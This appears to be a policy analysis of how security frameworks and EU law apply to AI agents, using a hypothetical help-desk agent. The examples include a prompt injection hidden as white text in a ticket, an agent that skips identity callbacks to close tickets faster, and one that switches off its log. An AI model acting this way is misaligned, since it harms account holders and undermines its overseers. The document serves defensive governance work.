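The method depends on accurate estimates. A careless provider could give the same wrongful reset a likelihood of 1, arrive at a score of 5 and add no controls. The standard offers some protection because it requires repeated assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and an auditor can ask what evidence supports the 1. But it contains no reference figure for how often hidden instructions succeed, so a poorly supported assessment that follows the steps may well pass.

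### The support agent in Annex A

Annex A has 37 organisational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological controls, most of them a single sentence long. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives advice on how to carry them out. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27002 : 2022* (2022) is also identical to the international version. Certification bodies audit against ISO/IEC 27001, which words each control as a requirement ("shall"), while ISO/IEC 27002 words its advice as recommendations ("should").

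Rooney matches fourteen of the controls to agents, including those on segregation of duties, inventory, suppliers, logging and monitoring. The list omits control 8.2 on privileged access, which is arguably the most relevant for an agent that resets accounts.

Control 5.9 requires an inventory of information and associated assets, with an owner for each. The provider would list the agent, its model, its tools and its stored notes. Under the guidance, a service's owner is accountable for how its assets operate, so the help desk manager would be accountable for a bad reset by the agent. The guidance also accepts that organisations cannot always record short-lived assets, such as a virtual machine that exists for a few minutes. Leaving out a helper agent that the main agent starts for one identity check is reasonable, but much activity could then go unlisted. Rooney points out that a coding agent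 can start ten such helpers unseen.

Controls 5.19 to 5.23 cover suppliers, including the company that develops the model. The guidance recommends that contracts provide for advance notice of changes and a right to refuse them, and that customers monitor new versions of what they buy. These measures suit a provider worried about silent model updates. The guidance also recommends obtaining assurance that products work as expected "without any unexpected or unwanted features", but no developer can honestly give that assurance for a large language model. It acknowledges that cloud contracts are often not negotiable, in which case the customer must assess the risk, add controls where necessary and have management accept the remaining risk. A small provider that rents a model from a large developer will probably be in this position.

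Control 8.2 restricts privileged access, meaning rights that ordinary users do not have. Its guidance covers software components and services as well as users, so it applies to the agent. It recommends granting these rights only for as long as a task takes, logging every use, and keeping them separate from everyday work such as reading email. The support agent breaks the last recommendation if it reads tickets and resets accounts under one login. The provider could give it one login for reading tickets and a second login, which expires after each reset, for changing accounts.

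Permissions of this kind still leave a gap, because the right to run the reset tool is the same whether the request came from a real employee or from a line of white text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides what an agent may do into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and argues that access control governs only data access. That understates ISO/IEC 27002, whose guidance on control 8.3 covers rights to write, delete and execute as well as to read.

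ISO 27001's control 8.15 requires logs. The guidance suggests recording the use of privileges, changes to identities and users' transactions, and it recommends that users, even privileged ones, be unable to delete records of their own activity. The provider should therefore give the agent's tools no access to the agent's logs. The suggested events do not include the text that led a program to act, so a provider could log every reset and still be unable to show which ticket caused it.

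Control 8.16 requires monitoring for anomalous behaviour. The guidance suggests setting a baseline of normal use from the usual time, place and frequency of each user's access. An agent works from the same server at all hours, so time and place are little help in spotting anomalies. The provider would do better to monitor which accounts the agent resets and the order in which it calls its tools. Under Clause 9.1, measurements should produce reproducible results. An agent may ignore a hidden instruction on one run and follow it on the next, so the provider has to send it the same test ticket many times and record how often it fails.

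### Whether an agent counts as a user

ISO/IEC 27002 defines a user as an interested party with access to the organisation's information systems, and an interested party as a person or organisation. The agent is neither, so it is not a user. But the provider is an organisation, and the definition gives suppliers as an example of users. So the provider is the user of the bank's systems, and the agent is one of the ways the provider gets access.

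The guidance on access mostly avoids this problem by using the wider term "entity", which covers software applications and services as well as people. The principle that access should extend only to what a task requires applies to entities, as does the advice on proving identity at login.

Under the guidance for control 5.16, on identity management, the identities of non-human entities should have "appropriately segregated approval and independent ongoing oversight". For the support agent, this means that the team that runs it should not be the only one to approve its login, and someone outside the team should keep checking how the agent uses it. Each identity should also correspond to one entity, and a person's identity should link to that person alone so that the organisation can hold them accountable. Running the agent under a branch manager's login goes against this guidance. Neither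 NIS2 nor DORA has an equally specific provision this strong in its main text.

Other parts of the guidance are written for human users and fit agents less well. The guidance recommends reviewing access rights after a promotion, a change of job or a departure, none of which apply to an agent. The list omits events that should prompt a review of an agent's access, such as a new tool or a new model. For privileged access, the guidance recommends choosing individuals with the necessary competence and making sure they know when they are using special rights.

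Only the guidance mentions non-human entities. The binding sentence in Annex A requires a certified organisation to manage the full life cycle of identities, without specifying whose. That is broad enough to cover the agent, so an auditor can ask how the provider creates, reviews and removes the agent's login. A provider that ignores the advice on independent oversight can still meet the control if it manages the login in another reasonable way.

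### Controls that assume an employee

The eight people controls in ISO 27001 apply only to humans. ISO/IEC 27002 defines personnel as people who work under the organisation's direction. Control 6.1 requires background checks on candidates, and the guidance describes checking references, qualifications and, for critical roles, credit or criminal records. Control 6.2 requires employment contracts that state security responsibilities. Control 6.3 requires training, and control 6.4 requires a disciplinary process, which should consider whether the breach was deliberate, whether it was a first offence and whether the person was properly trained. Clause 7.2 of ISO 27001, on competence, also covers only people.

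Before the agent arrived, a technician handled the bank's resets. The provider had checked the technician's past and explained how impostors talk their way into accounts, and it could dismiss the technician for ignoring the callback rule. The bank could trust the process partly because the technician had something to lose. The agent now does the same work without any of these safeguards, and the provider can mark the controls "not applicable to software" in its records.

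Defenders of the existing framework can reasonably reply that the people controls still apply to everybody who configures the agent, supervises it or approves its actions. Rooney suggests training those people not to automatically approve whatever a helpful agent proposes. For the agent itself, the provider must still determine all the controls that its risks make necessary, and ISO 27001 states that Annex A is incomplete. The provider could test the agent on difficult tickets before release instead of running a background check, and withdraw a tool after a failure instead of disciplining it. Some organisations also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, to help with this. But this approach depends on the provider noticing that a safeguard has disappeared. Comparing its controls with Annex A will not reveal the gap, because Annex A has no equivalent control for software.

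### What the SOC 2 criteria contain

SOC 2 has no equivalent of Annex A, so the company writes its own controls to meet the Trust Services Criteria. The current criteria date from 2017. The security category has 33 "common criteria" in nine groups, CC1 to CC9. The first five groups follow the 17 principles of COSO, a general American framework for internal control in companies, and the other four deal more directly with technology. The right-hand column of the table is an interpretation.

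| Group | Subject | What it could mean for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Control environment | A named manager answers for the agent |
| CC2 | Communication and information | Bank staff know how to report a wrongful reset |
| CC3 | Risk assessment | The provider considers hidden instructions in tickets |
| CC4 | Monitoring activities | Managers learn when a limit on the agent has stopped working |
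| CC5 | Control activities | Written procedures turn the limits into daily practice |
| CC6 | Logical and physical access | The agent has its own login with narrow permissions |
| CC7 | System operations | The provider detects and investigates an odd series of resets |
| CC8 | Change management | Somebody tests and approves a new model before release |
| CC9 | Risk mitigation | The provider assesses the model's developer |

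Among the optional categories, availability covers whether the service runs as promised, confidentiality covers sensitive business information, and privacy covers personal data. Processing integrity covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A customer worried that the agent will reset the wrong account would want processing integrity in the report. Without it, a reset that lets an attacker in still falls under security, but one that only locks out the wrong employee may get little attention.

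Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus" as guidance on what a good control might include. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) does not require anyone to assess whether a company has addressed each point, and management may adapt a point or replace it with something that suits the company better. The AICPA revised the points in late 2022 but did not change the criteria, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) and Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023).

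The points of focus for CC6.1, the main criterion on access, do cover software. One covers identification and authentication for "individuals and systems", according to the copy published by the cloud management vendor Cloudaware, *CC6.1-8 Manages Identification and Authentication*. Another, in Cloudaware's *CC6.1-9 Manages Credentials for Infrastructure and Software*, is for companies to register, authorise and document new software before giving it credentials, and to remove the credentials once they are no longer needed. The 2022 revision also encourages companies to consider system and service accounts alongside those of employees and contractors, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). An agent's login is a service account, so these points readily apply to it.

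The criterion itself requires organizations to secure access to protected information, without specifying who or what seeks access. CC6.2, which deals with registering and removing access, refers to "internal and external users". CC1 includes criteria on attracting competent individuals and holding them accountable, which raise the same difficulty as ISO's people controls. Much like the ISO standards, SOC 2 has binding text that is general enough to include an agent, but the wording that clearly includes one is advisory.

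The type of SOC 2 report matters if the provider changes models. A Type 1 report dated 1 March would not cover a change in April. A Type 2 report for January to June would, if the company had listed a control over model changes.

### Scope and carve-outs

The strongest objection to relying on either framework is that a company can keep its agents largely or entirely outside the examination and still obtain a clean result. Clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 27001 lets the organisation set the boundaries of its management system. The organisation must consider its dependencies on other organisations and the requirements of customers and regulators, which for the provider include NIS2, but it decides which of those requirements the management system will address. The obligation to assess a new agent applies only within those boundaries.

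SOC 2 gives management similar freedom. The criteria can apply to an entire company, a subsidiary or a division, according to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023). Management writes a description of the system under examination, and the accountants report on that system. The provider could describe its ticketing platform and treat the agent as a separate product. An accountant should object if the description leaves out something essential to the service, but a new agent that only some customers use might not be essential.

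A SOC 2 report can leave out the controls of the model's developer. In SOC 2, a supplier is a subservice organisation if a company depends on the supplier's controls to keep its promises to customers. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the supplier's relevant controls and the accountants test them, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the report omits those controls and names the types of control that the company assumes the supplier has. For the supplier's part, the accountants test only how the company monitors it.

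A large developer has little reason to let a small customer's auditors examine it, so the provider will almost certainly carve the developer out of its own SOC 2 report. The provider's report might then state an assumption that the developer restricts access to its systems and tests changes before release. To check that assumption, the bank has to obtain the developer's SOC 2 report and read its scope. That report may cover the servers that run the model and the staff who can reach them, but include no test of whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a ticket. If the provider treats the developer as an ordinary vendor and not a subservice organisation, its report may not even list the assumptions.

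A determined bank can still get better evidence. It can require in the contract that the agent be in scope, ask for the Statement of Applicability along with the certificate, and insist that the SOC 2 report cover processing integrity. ISO/IEC 27002 suggests contracts that give customers independent reports on a supplier's controls and a right to audit. But the frameworks don't require the provider to do any of this.

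Even when the agent is fully in scope, an ISO certificate confirms only that the company runs a management system that meets the standard, not that its systems are secure. Critics of certification often cite SolarWinds, an American software company whose network-management product, Orion, gave attackers a route into many government agencies and companies in 2020. The attackers inserted malicious code into official updates, which fewer than 18,000 customers installed, by the company's estimate. The intrusion is well documented, but it is evidence against certification only if a certificate or SOC 2 report then in force covered the systems on which the company built Orion, and that remains unconfirmed. A report on a separate cloud product would not have covered them.

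## The view that existing frameworks need added controls for agents

People who hold the middle view accept that the four frameworks leave organisations to choose many of their own controls. They think that the frameworks assign the right duties to the right organisations, but that companies and auditors still need shared, detailed guidance on how the general controls apply to software that chooses its own actions.

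Much of that detail is coming from security guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's publications do not bind a provider in Amsterdam, but ISO 27001 allows a company to take controls from any source. A provider that has to justify its measures to a NIS2 authority or a bank will find it easier to point to a published list than to defend its own judgement.

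### What a control overlay changes

US federal agencies must use NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, and many other organisations choose to. The catalogue has about a thousand entries, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are starter sets for systems of low, moderate and high impact. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. It can add, drop, reword or explain controls, or fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for weaknesses.

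In the presentation *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, two NIST specialists start from the premise that AI systems need largely the same controls as other software (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025). Under their method, an organisation picks a use of AI, assesses the risks, tailors controls to them and compares the result with the controls it already has. Their worked example is an attacker who corrupts a model so that it misbehaves. For that risk they list eleven controls, all from the existing catalogue, including least privilege, change control and software integrity checks.

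Control AC-6, on least privilege, shows how tailoring changes a control. NIST (2026) tailored it in an outline for a January workshop. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as software that screens job applications, but its text on AC-6 also mentions AI agents. The last row of the table illustrates how an overlay for agents might continue.

| Version of AC-6 | Content |
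|---|---|
| SP 800-53 catalogue | Users, and processes that act for them, get only the access that their assigned tasks need |
| January 2026 outline | Least privilege covers people and non-human identities, including AI agents. Organisations consider giving automated components their own unshared identities, and limit service accounts to particular data, model files and computing resources |
| Possible overlay for agents | The login that resets accounts works only on the account of the employee whose ticket is open, and never on an administrator's account |

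The catalogue already covers processes that act for a user, so the outline mainly settles whether an agent counts as one. The last row would help an auditor more, because they could try to reset another employee's account with the agent's login and see whether the system refuses. The control in that row would also stop the white-text attack on the finance director's account, since someone else submitted the ticket.

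NIST added only explanation to ten of the eleven controls the outline covers. For the other, on vulnerability scanning, it also specified that scans should happen when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. A provider that followed this advice would test the support agent again each time it moved to a new model. But NIST did not reword any of the requirements, so an assessor testing AC-6 would apply the same requirement as before, with better guidance on how to interpret it. The outline is an early draft, and NIST asked reviewers whether the series should include controls that the catalogue lacks.

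### The overlays for agents are still to come

In August 2025, NIST proposed five Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), two of which concern agents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes one for a single agent acting under limited human supervision and one for several agents that coordinate their actions. The news site DHInsights gives office copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents. The support agent would fall under the single-agent overlay while it works alone, and under the multi-agent overlay once it hands identity checks to another agent.

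The timetable has slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a draft of one overlay early in the US government's 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead published the annotated outline, in which it planned a general volume followed by four volumes of overlays, with both agent cases in the last. It expected drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and the finished series in 2027, "pending available resources".

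NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as its newest document after an update on 20 October 2026, and it listed no draft for agents. The update renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September requires federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The five planned cases stayed the same.

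Even a finished overlay would not be enough for the provider. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline. A provider certified to ISO 27001 has compared its controls with a different list, Annex A, so it would first have to work out which baseline controls it lacks. It would probably also need more than one overlay. NIST expects organisations that use several kinds of AI to combine overlays, and an agent that runs on a language model could fall under both the generative AI volume and the agent volume.

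### What NIST asked, and the replies

While NIST worked on the overlays, it asked the public what was different about agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January, with responses due by 9 March. The request covered only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded chatbots. NIST asked about three sources of risk: hostile data, such as hidden instructions in a document; models with deliberately planted backdoors; and models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security, for instance by achieving a goal as written but in a harmful way.

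Cybersecurity rules are usually written to address attacks or accidents, and a model that takes a harmful shortcut is neither in the ordinary sense. Suppose the provider rewards the support agent for closing tickets quickly, and the agent starts skipping callbacks because they take time. The bank's accounts are now less safe, even though nobody has attacked the agent and its code has no fault. NIST also asked whether some established cybersecurity practices may be unsuitable for agents, how far operators can undo an agent's unwanted actions, and what information a model's developer should give to companies that build on the model.

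*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's own account of the replies, published in May. The commenters, people who build, sell and use these systems, widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting, which closely matches the middle view.

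An outside review reached a similar result. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, went through more than 80 substantive comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks and not create a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, all took it. The requests that came up most often were:

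- an overlay or profile written for agents;
- a layer of ordinary software that enforces limits from outside the model;
- separate credentials for each agent, with a narrow scope;
- least privilege across tools and code;
- monitoring that can reverse an agent's actions;
- human approval that depends on the stakes.

Evidence supports the request for enforcement outside the model. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, two respondents cited attacks that adapted to defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. A rule that limits resets to the employee whose ticket is open does not depend on such defences.

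Some researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%, which today's agents don't reach. A support agent that handles 998 of 1,000 tickets correctly is 99.8% reliable, just below that range. At the top of the range, it could make only one mistake in 100,000 tickets. Password resets for branch staff may not need that standard, but the proposal gives a bank specific figures to argue from, which the text of DORA does not.

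The consensus deserves some caution because the respondents were not chosen to be representative. Companies that already use SP 800-53 save money if the government extends it, and trade associations asked for voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance. Respondents also agree less on the details. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wants operators to isolate agents in virtual machines because containers, the lighter alternative, share a core part of the operating system. Several identity companies want agents to have their own verifiable identities, but each is promoting its own approach.

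### NIST's other work on agents

In February 2026 NIST launched a programme to promote technical standards for agents. According to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the agency looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use when setting its own. The programme also aims to support open-source protocols for agents and research into their security and identity, and NIST promised further guidelines "in the months ahead". The initiative requires nothing of companies. In April, NIST (2026) listed overlays among its agent projects, alongside work on identifying and authorising agents, on which it has also published a separate paper.

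The guidance published so far deals mostly with incidents. In October 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) joined NIST to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They refer throughout to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, so they put the middle view into practice by adding agent-specific measures to an existing framework. For example, organisations should check and protect the monitoring tools themselves, and should verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume work after an incident.

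The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that an attacker directed do not count. If the support agent switched off a log because it slowed down a ticket, that could be a control incident. If it reset the finance director's account because an attacker had hidden instructions in a ticket as white text, that would be a more familiar kind of security incident. The provider has to prepare for both, but the October practices mainly address control incidents.

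NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, lists the revision among the future work that emerged from a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The provider's customers are more likely to ask for an audit report than for a NIST overlay. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has written controls for providers that need such reports. Its AI Controls Matrix builds on an older matrix for cloud services, and version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Most domains cover familiar areas such as access, logging, change control and suppliers. The model security domain is new and includes checking model files for tampering and testing models against hostile inputs.

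The matrix also assigns objectives to the companies in an AI supply chain, from the cloud host and the model's developer to the company that builds the application. This is useful for the support agent because an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 audit covers one organisation at a time. The bank could use the matrix to ask the provider which objectives it has taken on and which it leaves to the model's developer, and then look for any that neither company has accepted.

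No law requires companies to use the matrix, but the Alliance encourages them to through STAR for AI, a programme with a public register. At the first level, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls, which gives the bank a written statement but no independent check. The higher level adds an outside assessment and builds on certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

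Accountants can also test a company's controls against the matrix during a SOC 2 examination, because the American accounting profession's rules allow additional criteria alongside the usual ones. The bank might learn from an ordinary SOC 2 report that the provider approves changes to its software. An extended report could also describe how the provider tested the model against hidden instructions, how many of those tests the accountants examined, and what exceptions they found.

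The extension doesn't solve SOC 2's scope problems, so the customer still has to check whether the report covers the agent and how it treats the model's developer.

### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27090 and ETSI EN 304 223

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, and independent bodies can certify companies against it. It shares its general structure with ISO 27001, so a company can run the two together. Its main addition is an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society. If the support agent locks the wrong employee out, an information security assessment might record a short loss of availability. An assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 should also cover the effect on the employee, who may miss a payroll deadline and have no person to complain to.

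The standard's annex has 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality, the intended use of a system, event logs and relations with suppliers. The provider would have to write down what the agent is for and monitor whether people use it that way. But the annex has no control on which tools an agent may call, how it passes authority to another agent or what it may keep in memory. From a certificate, the bank would learn that the provider manages its AI in an orderly way, but very little about the agent's permissions.

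ISO/IEC 27090 addresses the technical problem more directly, with guidance on detecting and reducing security threats specific to AI systems, such as manipulated training data. The responsible committee circulated a draft international standard in 2025. Like ISO/IEC 27002, the document sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it.

The European standards body ETSI went further with EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. Unlike ISO/IEC 27090, it sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the British government published a year earlier, and its 13 principles cover a system from design to retirement. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its developers and operators must grant it only the permissions it needs to function and assess the risk of those permissions. They must also log what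 the system does and test it again after a major update as if it were a new version.

The rule on permissions is the most useful of these for the support agent. It makes least privilege a requirement that clearly covers the AI system's own access, while Annex A of ISO 27001 is more general. The standard gives less detail on agents that hand work to each other.

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, also has more legal weight in the EU than anything from NIST or the Cloud Security Alliance. It is voluntary, but Article 21(1) of NIS2 requires security measures to take relevant European and international standards into account "where applicable". An authority could therefore ask the provider why it departed from the standard. The provider could give a good reason, but would struggle to defend never having looked at it. Compliance with EN 304 223 would not prove compliance with NIS2.

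### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance written specifically for agents, in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, name the people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. It also recommends that organisations decide in advance which actions need human approval, and warns that people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them.

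That warning applies to the human checks BaFin recommends for language models. If a help desk manager has to approve 200 resets a day, the approval log will look complete, but the manager may have read almost none of the requests. Requiring approval only for senior accounts, or only for unusual requests, would give the manager fewer cases to review and a better chance of spotting a bad one.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency took the overlay approach. In October 2025 it consulted on an addendum that extends its guidelines on securing AI systems to agents. One of the two documents covers how an organisation governs its agents and the other covers technical security, roughly the same split as between ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001. Neither document creates a legal duty.

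### Objections to added controls

Critics point out that a company can ignore any of these documents without penalty. NIST states that its overlays are voluntary and that organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The companies that most need such controls, such as those whose employees connect agents to company systems without telling anyone, are the least likely to read them.

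Wallsten and Oh Lam think this underrates voluntary standards. They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and federal buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. The European equivalents would be a bank's contract with its provider and the duty in NIS2 to consider relevant standards. These routes help some organizations more than others. A bank has a procurement department that can demand an extended SOC 2 report, while a small water company that buys the same agent may not know that such a report exists.

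Organisations also have to match each new document with the others. The comments to NIST relied on at least seven frameworks, among them SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 42001 and two catalogues of attack techniques and risks. Publishers offer mappings, usually tables that pair each control in one document with its nearest equivalent in another. But paired controls can cover the same topic and have different requirements. Control 8.2 of ISO 27001 requires an organisation to restrict and manage privileged access, while AC-6 in SP 800-53 requires it to grant only the access that a task needs. If an agent has administrator rights it never needed, a provider that approves, records and regularly reviews those rights arguably meets control 8.2. The provider does not meet AC-6, even if a mapping pairs the two controls.

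Smaller companies bear more of this cost. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut its members out. Wallsten and Oh Lam think no company is currently strong enough to dictate the framework. They worry more that whichever agent identity design NIST adopts will become the default and give the company that devised it a lasting advantage.

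Another complaint is that the people who propose added controls often sell them. The Cloud Security Alliance runs the register that companies join, certification bodies charge for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and identity vendors told NIST that agents need better identities. This is a reasonable objection to claims that a particular certificate is necessary. It is a weaker objection to the controls themselves, because outsiders can judge them on their merits and NIST sells no certificates. The other side has commercial interests too. Rooney, who sees no need for a second audit, works for a vendor of agent-control software.

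The most technical objection is that a framework that certifies components one by one will pass a system whose agents cause harm by interacting, as the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argued in its response to NIST. Suppose the support agent hands identity checks to a second agent. The second agent confirms that the name in the ticket belongs to a real employee, which is all its instructions require. The support agent takes this to mean that the employee sent the ticket, and resets the account. Neither agent has checked who sent the ticket, but each has narrow permissions, its own login and a complete log, and would pass an audit on its own. An overlay for multi-agent systems could require a test of the whole chain, and NIST plans to publish one in the last volume of its series.

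## The view that the laws themselves must change

An overlay for chains of agents would protect the bank only if every company in the chain used it, and the bank can set terms only in its own contracts. People who think the laws must change start from this limit. They argue that some of the companies that make an agent risky have no binding security duty for it, so better guidance on how to meet that duty would not help.

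Nannini and colleagues make the fullest case for changing the laws. Their April 2026 paper examines how the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and at least ten other EU laws apply to agents. Much of it is a compliance manual for companies that build agents. They accept that existing law covers agents in principle, but they trace several problems to the design of the law itself. They want changes to legislation and technical standards, as well as more research.

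### One agent, many laws

An agent's external actions determine which laws apply to it, so Nannini and colleagues advise providers to check whether each of the agent's tools processes personal data, connects to a smart device, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. For each condition a tool meets, at least one more law applies.

The support agent reads tickets with employees' names in them, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, applies alongside NIS2 and DORA. In an afternoon, and without changing the model, an engineer could add a tool that searches an employee's mailbox for a lost message. As Nannini and colleagues interpret the law, the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, would then apply too.

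The technical standards that should help companies comply also overlap. Committees at ISO/IEC, ETSI and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have all worked on cybersecurity for AI, and Nannini and colleagues found no published table showing how their requirements correspond. Ordinary payroll software also falls under several laws, but an agent's range of actions can grow more quickly, bringing it under more laws.

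### Product law and software that keeps changing

The AI Act is one of more than 70 EU laws on products, from toys to medical devices. Under these laws, a manufacturer checks a product against the legal requirements before selling it, documents the result and declares that the product complies. If the manufacturer later changes the product enough, it must repeat the process. This works for a firmware update, which has a version number and a release date. The support agent's note about the treasury team's mailbox may change how the agent handles the next ticket, but it has no version number or release date. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework". It is unsettled whether a slow change of this kind can count as a "substantial modification" under the Act.

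Testing before release is also harder for agents. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths. With 10 tools and six steps, that is a million paths, before counting the tickets that could start each one. No provider can test them all, but the same is true of most large programs, and the draft standards require measured performance within known limits, not identical output every time. According to the paper, the real difficulty is that companies lack the monitoring tools to show that an agent has stayed within those limits.

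Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider that cannot trace a high-risk agent's behavioural drift cannot lawfully sell it in the EU today. This conclusion also supports the opposing view. If the AI Act already keeps such agents off the market, the problem for their makers is that the law is too strict for the technology, not that it leaves a risk uncovered.

Their point about tools is stronger evidence of a gap. Some agents can find a tool in an online registry and start using it during a task. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, but the provider cannot sign one with a supplier that the agent has not yet found. The supplier is usually not a provider of an AI system or a model, so it has almost no duties under the Act.

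### Security duties that miss some agents

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to build security into "products with digital elements" and to fix weaknesses after sale. It covers standalone software, and Mishcon de Reya says most AI agents fall within its scope. Nannini and colleagues are more doubtful, noting that an agent offered purely as a web service may fall outside the Act unless it is part of a connected device or of software that customers install.

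Two companies could sell nearly identical agents and have different duties under the Act, depending on how they deliver the agents. A coding agent that developers download is a product. The support agent runs on the provider's servers, so it is probably a service. If the provider also sold the bank a small program to connect the two systems, that program would be a product, and the Act would cover the remote processing the program needs to work.

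This gap is partly deliberate, because the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act point to NIS2 as the law for cloud services. But a firm with 30 employees that sells a web-based support agent to a chain of clothing shops is normally too small for NIS2. The Cyber Resilience Act may not cover its service, and its customer is not a financial firm under DORA. The firm's main binding security duty might then come from the GDPR, which protects personal data and would do little about an agent that corrupts stock records.

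Even when the Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI agent, the manufacturer will have little specific guidance. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and their remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Standards bodies are preparing 41 standards for the Act, 26 of them for particular kinds of product such as browsers and password managers, but none for AI agents. Most of the general technical standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the remaining duties apply.

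Article 15 of the AI Act deals more directly with attacks on AI. It requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It applies only to high-risk systems, which are AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices, and those for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applications is high-risk, but the support agent almost certainly is not, even though it can open the finance director's account. If the support agent's model is among the most capable, the model's developer has cybersecurity duties under Article 55, but these cover only the model, not the tools that the provider connects to it.

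NIS2 and DORA fill much of this gap for the support agent, since both require protection regardless of the system's category. The gap matters more where neither law applies, as with the 30-person firm.

Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* also argues that the attacks listed in Article 15, such as corrupted training data and inputs that trick a model into a mistake, are older and simpler than the attacks on agents. A court could still treat the white text in a ticket as an input that tricks a model, and Article 15's wording does not limit companies' duties to the listed attacks.

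CEN and CENELEC are turning Article 15 into a technical standard, prEN 18282. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. According to Nannini and colleagues, the drafting came before two catalogues of agent attacks that security specialists now use. These are an academic survey by Kim and others, which sorts the attacks into five groups, and a top ten of risks that OWASP, a software security non-profit, published in December 2025. By Nannini and colleagues' count, the draft standards deal substantively with two matters, prompt injection and excessive permissions. The drafts leave out attacks that pass between agents, attacks through an agent's interfaces, and failures of control over autonomous behaviour. Most of the drafts were confidential, so Nannini and colleagues described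 them by their published scope, not clause by clause.

This is the weakest of their arguments for new legislation, because CEN and CENELEC can revise a standard without a vote in Parliament, and a company that follows an incomplete standard must still comply with Article 15.

### What has changed since April 2026

High-risk duties under the AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In March, Parliament and the governments' Council both backed delaying them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They agreed on the amending law in May, but in late June Mishcon de Reya still described the December 2027 date as a possibility. Companies with a high-risk agent should confirm the dates in the Official Journal, because the original date stands unless a published amendment replaced it in time. Article 15 does not cover the support agent on either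 timetable.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the developers of general-purpose models, does not appear to have published any guidance specifically about agents by early December 2026. In its published answers to common questions, it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", but says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it poses a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties for its developer. The Commission also missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It did publish guidelines on 20 July, but these concern duties that help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, as Piñeiro reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (2026).

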